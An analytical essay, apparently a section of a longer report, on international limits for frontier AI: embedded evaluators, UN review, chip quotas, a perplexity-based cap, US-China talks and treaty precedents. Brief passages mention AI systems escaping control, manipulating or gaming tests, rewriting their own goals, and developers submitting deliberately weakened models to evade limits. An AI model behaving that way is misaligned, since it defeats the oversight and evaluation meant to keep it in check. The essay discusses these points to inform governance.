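Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares offices with some of them. SE Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these people, and that METR has too few staff for the task.

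Anthropic gave up its veto a month after SE Gyges wrote, which answers part of the criticism. METR's published doubts also suggest that its ties to Anthropic have not made it docile. But the central objection still holds, because METR cannot make the company do anything and can return only if invited. A reviewer in that position may avoid the harshest conclusion to keep its access, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

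More independence would not fix the shortage of claims to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns that talk of verifying and auditing companies is premature because they rarely make standardised claims about risk that anyone could prove false. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute making a similar point, that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe. However, a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill probably is safe in that respect.

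Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have an easier task, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every country and scientists have agreed on how to estimate emissions from fuel sales and factory output.

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents operating without permission inside the companies that built them (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). A joint review is closer to what an international reviewer would need than a review of a single company, because the same people can apply the same questions to each company.

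### Could the UN review national pledges?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body is charged with reviewing countries, and so far countries have no pledges for them to review.

The panel has to summarise existing research once a year without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI. It therefore resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which does not judge national pledges either. But the climate panel gave governments the accounting methods that every Paris report uses. The AI panel could similarly standardise how to count training compute or report dangerous-capability test results. This would address Cotra's complaint more directly than another auditor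 would.

The UN dialogue could hold sessions in which governments question one another about their pledges, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Every UN member can attend, which helps legitimacy but may discourage candour. A few companies hold the information such a review would need, and neither the dialogue nor the UN panel has a right to see it. The United States, where many of those companies are based, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. A UN review would probably have to rely, at least at first, on what national AI safety institutes chose to share.

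### A quota that one country set for the others

The United States made the only attempt to allot computing power country by country. President Joe Biden's administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. It divided countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips each country outside the first group could import.

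| Group | Members | Limit on advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
| Second | Most other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland | About 50,000 for each country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Licences refused by default |

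The rule set the cap in "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and precision. Each country in the second group could import 790 million units over the three years. An H100, then Nvidia's standard chip for training AI, counts for 15,824 units, so the cap came to about 50,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed in the earlier example, 50,000 chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for nine of the 100-day training runs.

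A country could get more chips in several ways. A government that aligned its export controls with America's could double its cap. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap. A company based in the second group could apply for a separate allowance, which was to rise to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. With Washington's approval, cloud companies from the first group could build data centres that did not count towards the caps. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in first-group countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country.

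The basic cap was not based on any measure of need or ability. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Iceland, with fewer than 400,000, had the same cap, equal to one chip for about every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders. The US government grouped countries by how far it trusted them and applied the same basic cap to everyone in the middle group. There was no world total, since the most trusted group could buy as many chips as it wanted. The rule was meant to keep chips from reaching China and to keep the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries, so it served more to restrict other countries than to limit AI overall.

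The capped countries objected at once. Ten members of the European Union were in the first group and 17 in the second, even though the EU has a single market. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the same day that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest. Poland, a NATO member that buys large amounts of American weapons, protested about being in the second group. American companies objected at least as strongly. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers.

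Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, President Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time. That same week Trump visited the Gulf, and news agencies reported a preliminary deal to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, ten times its cap under the rule for the whole three-year period.

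The episode is weak evidence against allocation formulas. The capped countries had not negotiated the rule, received nothing in return for it, and could not have worked out from any published indicator which group they would be in. They would probably have been less offended by a formula that gave Poland and Germany different numbers by applying the same criterion to both. The rule also did not last long enough to show whether caps would have slowed anyone down. It showed that governments could write a national compute quota in countable units, and that the country controlling the supply can abandon a quota as easily as it imposes one.

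### Company leaders call for a slower pace

A common rule for AI got its most prominent support in September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments related to slowing down. The Atlantic Council asked its experts to assess these commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Cotra traces the calls for a slowdown to a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and to signs that progress was speeding up. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results.

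In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators so that others could check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and METR's team had access a month later. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later wrote. Both companies made substantial sacrifices, but each set its own terms and chose how long they would last.

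The joint agreement that followed was much weaker. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies also agreed to keep their systems from hacking others, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Amodei called it only a start. He may be right, since the text mentions possible future laws and Trump was considering a ten-person board to oversee safety.

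The accord is shallow because it contains no limit on compute or capability and no penalty. It is also narrower than the Seoul commitments, since all six signatories are American. The public may support something stronger. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a number that limits could use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, called pretraining, in which it learns from a huge body of writing and code. For each fragment of a test text, the model assigns a probability to the fragment that comes next. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

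loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct fragment)

N is the number of fragments. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so a lower value of either means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

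Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of limits on loss and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a certain milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who supported the idea, noting that a limit on loss, unlike a ceiling on training compute, does not become looser as pretraining becomes more efficient. Cotra also welcomed the measure and hoped other companies would publish theirs.

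Anthropic did so on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. His most serious objection is that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, sees the same problem in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. If companies had frozen loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2.

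Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A cap on carbon dioxide alone would create a similar problem if factories could switch to a process that released methane. The Kyoto Protocol dealt with this by counting six gases together, but nobody has a conversion rate between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

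In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow AI progress. He compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, choosing ones with equal perplexity but different release dates. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. At that rate, two years of progress would take nearly four under a cap. Ivanov presents this as the largest slowdown a cap could achieve, because developers unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. He also doubts that the result applies to the leading closed models. Even so, halving the speed of progress would be a larger effect than anyone has shown for the Seoul commitments.

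The companies' figures are not comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code, and some code is more repetitive and so easier to predict. Models also divide text into fragments differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the page into 250 fragments and the other into 200, their average losses per fragment are 0.8 and 1.0, and only the second would appear to be far from a limit of 0.76. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but a shared limit would also need a shared test text. Someone would have to keep that text secret, since a developer could lower its loss by training on it. A developer could also raise its loss to stay within the limit by submitting a deliberately weakened model. Mowshowitz is less worried about comparisons and thinks each company's own trend would be useful enough at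 first.

The proposal combines two of the designs. All companies would have the same limit, but each would adopt it voluntarily and measure its own compliance, as countries do with their Paris pledges. Weitzman's argument for a common price does not apply here, because a company that accepts a stricter limit cannot be sure that its rivals will be held to it. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier or government overseer. Kaplan's reply suggests using evaluators embedded in the companies. These evaluators could at least run the same test on every company's models, if all the companies let them in.

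## Which climate lessons carry over to AI

Evaluators inside American companies cannot tell Americans what Chinese developers are doing, and China has little reason to rely on those evaluators' reports. A limit that both countries trusted would need an agreement between their governments. Climate treaties are a useful guide to such an agreement where limiting AI is like limiting emissions, but they can mislead where the two differ.

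| Feature | Climate | Frontier AI | What it favours for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that matter | Dozens of large emitters | Mainly two, plus those that make the chips | A demanding deal over wide, weak pledges |
| Source of harm | Total emissions over decades | Possibly a single training run | A common ceiling |
| Effect of restraint on rivals | Mostly a matter of money | May give up a strategic lead | Limits that each side accepts only if the other does |
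| Verification | Established methods of estimating emissions | Mostly companies' own figures | Limits on chips, which a formula could divide |
| How fast a limit ages | Slowly | Within a year or so | Frequent revision, as in pledge and review |
| Who causes the harm | Billions of people and firms | A few companies | A common ceiling, applied through licences |

### How many countries matter depends on the danger

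The United States and China train most of the leading AI models. In Harstad's model, demanding commitments are better when only two countries matter, because there are no other countries for weaker commitments to attract. The main argument for Paris-style pledges, that they bring in reluctant countries, is therefore much weaker for frontier training.

More countries matter if the danger is misuse of models that already exist. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that few states have nuclear arsenals, whereas AI spreads widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handled about two-thirds of the traffic from what OpenRouter calls the Global South. A ceiling on new training runs would not restrict models that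 people can already download.

The number of members also matters less when one training run could cause the harm. Suppose that, without limits, the leading country has a 10 per cent chance of causing an AI disaster over some period, its main rival 5 per cent, and eight other countries 0.5 per cent each. Joining a treaty reduces a country's chance to zero. With no treaty, the overall risk is about 18 per cent. It falls to 14.5 per cent if only the eight other countries join, and to about 4 per cent if only the leading country and its main rival do.

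As these invented numbers also illustrate, an AI treaty with gaps can still remove most of the risk, provided the leading developers are inside it. This weakens the common objection that a treaty is useless if even one country can break it. The gaps would become more dangerous as countries outside the treaty caught up, or if developers moved to those countries.

### What the United States and China have agreed

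Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed the calls for a slowdown that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made in September 2026. Donald Trump argued that regulation would help China, and has often said that the nation that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). An essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for cooperating with China while keeping American restrictions on chip sales to it. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

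Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

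The incident channel is more limited than it sounds. Yang describes it as an open line between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing technical body to support it. As of mid-November, neither side had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models as part of the dialogue (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

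The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes beyond a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

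The military promise is a common rule that is easy to accept because neither government has to give up a weapon or slow down a company. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a human had made a decision or merely pressed a button to approve it.

*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the status of the dialogue was unclear by early December, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gao thought restrictions should target systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, had warned in November that AI could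 threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down either. China might therefore be more likely to accept a limit on specific capabilities than a limit on the pace of development.

### Every limit affects the lead

Limits on AI are harder to separate from the balance of power between countries than limits on emissions are. An emissions cut costs a country money, but emitting less than a rival does not in itself make the country weaker. Suppose country P's largest AI training run uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and country Q's uses 10²⁶. If both halve their runs, P's largest run is still three times the size of Q's. If both accept a ceiling of 10²⁶, P loses its advantage and Q loses only the chance to grow. If the ceiling is 3 × 10²⁶, P has to stop growing and Q can catch up.

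Q has good reason to reject the first limit, and P the other two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to hold back China's AI development, which they call "throttling", to encourage a mutual deal.

Such a threat could work by making China worse off without a deal. A treaty that freezes the gap with the United States is unattractive to China if it expects to close that gap within two years. But if China expects American restrictions to widen the gap, it has more to gain from a treaty that lifts those restrictions and lets it catch up slowly. The United States would have to give up part of its lead in return.

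The American lead over China may not be large. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead. With a small lead, the United States would give up less by accepting equal terms, but China would have more hope of winning without a deal.

The United States already uses the most obvious form of throttling, which is to restrict China's access to chips. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules further, including for Chinese customers who rent chips in other countries. Bessent says that China has ordered few H200s because it is building its own supply, which he thinks is many years behind. If he is right, the United States can still offer China valuable access to chips, but that access will matter less as Chinese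 chips improve. China would also need assurance that the restrictions would stay lifted once it had slowed down. The threat of throttling might also convince Chinese officials that American concern about safety is mainly a way to contain China.

### The naval treaty that divided power by ratio

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five rival powers agreed to fixed, unequal shares. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3.

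The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, based the ratio on existing fleets, including ships under construction. This form of grandfathering led to an argument about which ships to count. Hughes treated Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished and wanted Japan to scrap it. Japan insisted it was complete and kept it, so the other two countries took extra ships to restore the ratio.

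Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of the American total instead of 60. They believed an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as large as the defending one. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent and 1.67 times at 60 per cent. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 per cent because he thought Japan could not win a building race against American industry. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read telegrams from Tokyo and knew that Japan would settle for 60.

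The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty stopped the battleship race for about 15 years. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and apart from two British ships that the treaty permitted, none began another battleship until 1937. Competition moved to cruisers. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not limit how many a country could have, so navies built many close to that size. A ceiling on individual AI training runs could similarly lead to many runs just below the ceiling.

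In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited the number of cruisers as well. It allowed Japan about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and equal tonnage in submarines. Many Japanese officers still considered the terms humiliating, and critics accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, of overriding the naval staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

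Japan later demanded the same upper limit for every major navy. The United States and Britain refused, partly because their fleets had to cover several oceans. A Japanese fleet of equal size, concentrated in the western Pacific, would have been stronger there than either of theirs. In December 1934 Japan gave notice to end the Washington treaty, which expired for all parties two years later.

Resentment of the ratio was only one cause. By then the Japanese army had seized Manchuria, Japan had announced its departure from the League of Nations, and the US Congress had authorised building up to the treaty limits. But the ratio gave opponents of the treaty a simple grievance, and each new negotiation revived it. Japan's leaders rejected a limit that may have helped their country, since the United States could have built far more ships without it.

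The naval treaty suggests that China might accept a smaller share for a while in return for something else of value, but would probably object more strongly as its industry grew. A formula that recalculated the shares every year would handle growth better than a fixed ratio, though it would require the United States to accept a shrinking share. Equal ceilings would avoid the insult of a smaller share, but could still favour whichever country had better algorithms or more engineers.

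### A pact without trust

Countries can keep an agreement without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree on which catastrophes to prevent and leave aside their disputes over censorship, surveillance and values. They would agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate how fast AI should advance. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. If dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified work.

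This fits Gao's preference for restricting dangerous systems rather than progress in general. But the leading country will usually see the warning signs first. If only that country has to stop, its rival catches up. If both have to stop, the rival must do so because of something that happened in a foreign laboratory, and may suspect that the leader declared an emergency to protect its lead. The two governments would therefore have to agree on who may declare that a threshold has been crossed and which countries must respond.

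Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that each country is better off complying. In simple terms, a country will comply if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If cheating is worth 10 billion dollars and inspectors have an even chance of detecting it, the penalty must exceed 20 billion to deter it. With AI, however, a country that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish, so inspectors would have to detect the cheating before the forbidden model was finished.

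The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, offers a more promising model of review than the Paris Agreement because a bad assessment has a financial cost. Its members, which include the United States and China, assess one another against common standards, and countries with serious failings can end up on public lists that make foreign banks wary of them. A similar system for AI would need buyers or suppliers willing to avoid a country with a bad assessment.

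### What inspectors could check today

Hiding 5 per cent of a country's emissions adds 5 per cent to its contribution to the problem, but hiding 5 per cent of its computing power might conceal the only training run that matters. In the earlier example of a compute budget, country P used 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If it concealed 5 per cent of that, it could complete three secret runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each.

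Physical inspection is the most practical way to verify limits on AI for now. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. They think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make chips. They also expect interviews and protection for whistleblowers to help.

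Proving what the chips are doing is much harder. Developers can spread one training run across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might need monitoring. A group of 5,000 chips like those in the earlier example would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than six days, one of 10²⁵ in 58 days and one of 10²⁶ in 19 months. The lower ceilings that some proposals favour would therefore require inspectors to watch many more sites.

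One possible solution is to limit the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed for a big training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the company's code.

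Better tools for monitoring and enforcing limits will take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of using hardware for this and found that those a treaty most needs are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use has reached 95 per cent accuracy, but in data centres where nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari also expects chipmaking to spread to more countries, so the best opportunity to install such controls may pass before they are ready.

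A limit on chips would be easier to enforce soon than a limit on how countries use them. But a formula could divide chips among countries, which would bring back the arguments over shares. A common ceiling on training runs would be harder to verify, which partly offsets the case for it.

### A few companies would have to obey

Most people cause some greenhouse gas emissions, so governments need a mix of taxes, standards and subsidies suited to their own economies. Self-set pledges give them room for this. Governments have less need to choose their own kind of target for AI, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and a government can require each of them to hold a licence.

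Companies can also make a national pledge harder to keep or judge. They know their own plans better than their government does, and they may lobby for rules that hurt competitors. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, told the Hong Kong forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He favoured mandatory incident reporting, which would give governments information without relying on companies' goodwill.

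Governments may be less reliable regulators if they want the forbidden models themselves. Scher and Thiergart assume that states will play a major part in AI development and will help hide violations. A treaty would then have to bind military and intelligence agencies as well as companies, and those agencies are the least likely to welcome inspectors.

### How long a limit should last

A ceiling on training compute becomes outdated faster than a climate target, which is usually still useful after five years. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assumed for their draft treaty, a ceiling left unchanged for one year would permit models that would have needed three times as much compute when it was set. After five years, the length of a Paris pledge cycle, it would permit models that would have needed 243 times as much.

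Finke surveyed eight international agreements and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly dealt with a single country wanting to leave. Finke proposes an AI treaty with a compute ceiling that applies from the start and lasts five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

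| | First period | Extension | Notice a country must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | No end date, with new pledges every five years | Not needed | One year, once the agreement has been in force for three |
| Washington Naval Treaty | About 14 years | Continued until a country gave notice | Two years |
| New START (nuclear weapons, 2010) | Ten years | Up to five years | Three months |
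| Finke's AI proposal | Five years | Two years | Four months |

Finke borrows the two stages from the ozone treaties but changes their order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research, and the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits first and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later.

The four-month notice period is based on how fast a country outside the treaty could catch up. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months. If an outsider started building one large enough to reach the ceiling, members would have time to leave before it was ready. A country that withdrew would have to cite extraordinary events, as several arms treaties require. Such clauses can lead to disputes, and many countries still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation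 Treaty. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the naval treaty.

A short notice period also gives members little warning. A government that planned to leave could collect chips under the pretext of serving customers, give notice, and begin a 100-day training run four months later. The other members would have about seven months to respond before the run finished. In climate policy, the damage from one country's departure accumulates slowly, so the length of the notice period matters much less.

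The fixed term has a similar weakness. Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to expire will prepare for that day. Since an extension needs agreement, a country that wants the limit to end only has to refuse to extend it. Governments could instead keep the limit in place until they agreed to change it, but a country that feared staying behind permanently would then be less willing to sign.

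Finke's conditions are also about raising the ceiling, but better training methods would require lowering it. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without a new ratification. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, but they might accept a ceiling that fell automatically by an agreed fraction each year unless both chose to stop it.

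### Is climate the right comparison?

Several writers prefer models other than climate treaties. Finke considers START, the 1991 nuclear weapons treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, perhaps the closest precedent. The treaty bound two main rivals to detailed technical limits and inspections. Yang thinks the Cold War hotline fits only part of the problem, and that AI risk needs an early-warning system more like those for infectious disease. Gong compares AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

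The best comparison for AI depends on the danger. Arms control suits a contest between two governments, disease surveillance suits a harmful model that spreads through many countries, and aviation suits faults in products that companies want to sell. Climate diplomacy is most useful for working out how unequal countries can divide the burden of a common goal. It is a poor model for acting quickly, since Kyoto's targets became law 13 years after governments adopted the framework convention.

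All of these precedents also concern things that people understood better than they now understand advanced AI. Governments knew what a warhead could do before they agreed to count warheads, but they would have to set a limit on AI while experts still disagreed about where the danger begins. This is a good reason to revise the limit often, whichever precedent they follow.

### Countries with little AI industry

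Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so their signatures on a treaty would add little to safety at first. They still have a claim to take part, because an AI disaster could harm them too and a treaty might require them to give up the chance to develop advanced AI of their own. If China can reasonably object to permanent second place, Kenya or Peru can object to being kept much further behind.

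The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty limited only their own fleets, so they did not face this problem in the same way. An AI treaty would probably restrict countries that had no part in writing it, for example by refusing them chips or requiring inspections. Those countries could reasonably see an agreement between the United States and China as a cartel. The United Nations would give them a forum, and Xi has urged it to take a leading role in regulating AI.

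Their cooperation could also become important for safety. The United Arab Emirates has few leading developers, but its preliminary deal with the Trump administration covers 500,000 chips a year. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, one year's chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days. A country with money and cheap electricity could quickly become a place to evade the treaty.

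The United States and China could include other countries without giving each of them a veto. They could publish their testing methods, invite inspectors from several regions and consult other governments before changing the ceiling. They could also extend the new incident channel, which so far connects only the two of them. A country whose banks or hospitals run on an American or Chinese model needs to know quickly if that model behaves dangerously, and neither leader would lose its lead in AI by passing on the warning.
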